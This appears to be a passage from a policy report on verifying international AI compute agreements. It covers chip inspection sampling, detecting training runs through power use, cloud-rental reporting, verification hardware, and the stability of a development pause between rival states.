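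Inspectors could check a random sample of chips. To have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of 10,000 misused chips, they would need to examine:

log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − 10,000 ÷ 20,200,000) ≈ 4,650 chips

Four rounds a year would require about 18,600 checks, compared with Baker's estimate of 140,000 items in the IAEA's yearly inventories. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. The number of checks would also grow as algorithms improved. If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, after two years 100 chips could do the work that 10,000 do now, and each round would require about 465,000 checks.

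The best answer to the objection about dual use is that large training clusters are visible. Daley points out that such a cluster is an industrial installation that needs power, cooling and fast connections, and can produce evidence before the model is finished. The Lowy Institute cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish training from other computing. Inspectors might then recognise a large training run, though they would still not know what the model was for.

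Automatic reporting could solve much of the problem of speed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with inspectors visiting when they see an anomaly. An unexplained anomaly in computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful patron. The system would have to be very accurate. If 1,000 campuses sent hourly readings and one reading in 100,000 was a false alarm, inspectors would face about 88 false alarms a year.

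### What better drafting can repair

Negotiators could fix the reporting calendar by requiring notice before each large training run and an update if the run grows. They could also make a missing notice a violation in itself, as in Daley's example.

To cover remote use, every company that rents out accelerators could report customers who use more than, say, one million accelerator-hours in a year, along with those customers' parent companies. Cedar's 90-day run takes 21.6 million hours, or 7.2 million in each of the three countries, so all three reports would name Cedar and the verification body could add up the hours. A developer could still hide its use by renting through companies with no visible link to it.

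The threshold could fall every year unless the parties voted to keep it unchanged. This would keep the rule relevant, but it would bring in more developers each year and eventually require reports on clusters that inspectors could not find. The parties should not require consensus for changes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes accusations that Russia has single-handedly blocked updates to the export control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus.

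### What needs new technical checks

Inspectors need a way to confirm how much compute a training run used without learning how the company trains its models. Daley describes a self-reinforcing problem in which a government that fears spying restricts the data it provides, its rival becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the request makes the first government more afraid. Daley proposes equipment that releases only the answer to an agreed question and lets the inspected side confirm what was released. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work against a hostile state.

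Until such equipment is reliable, inspectors could switch chips off instead. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a dependable last resort for registered chips, because inspectors know which buildings house them. Switching chips off would also stop their commercial work, so governments would probably do it only for small numbers of chips or in a crisis.

### What remains

Neither better drafting nor any existing device can prove that a state has deleted its last copy of a model. Small hidden clusters are also likely to remain a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed for a violation fell, inspectors could still monitor registered chips and track new ones but would lose the ability to find hidden chips.

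A pause in AI development might become less stable even if every declaration were accurate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that stop advancing while their stocks of compute keep growing. With each month that passed, a country that secretly resumed work could reach the old frontier faster, leaving the other less time to respond. In one example, the conditions for cooperation last 18.9 months, though that figure depends on the model's assumptions. To remove the underlying problem, the parties would have to limit the growth of their stocks as well as report it.

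Governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments rather than results of technical analysis. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspections. An AI agreement could make a similar compromise by covering large campuses and leaving out clusters that nobody can reliably find. That compromise would become less useful each year as smaller clusters became able to train dangerous models.
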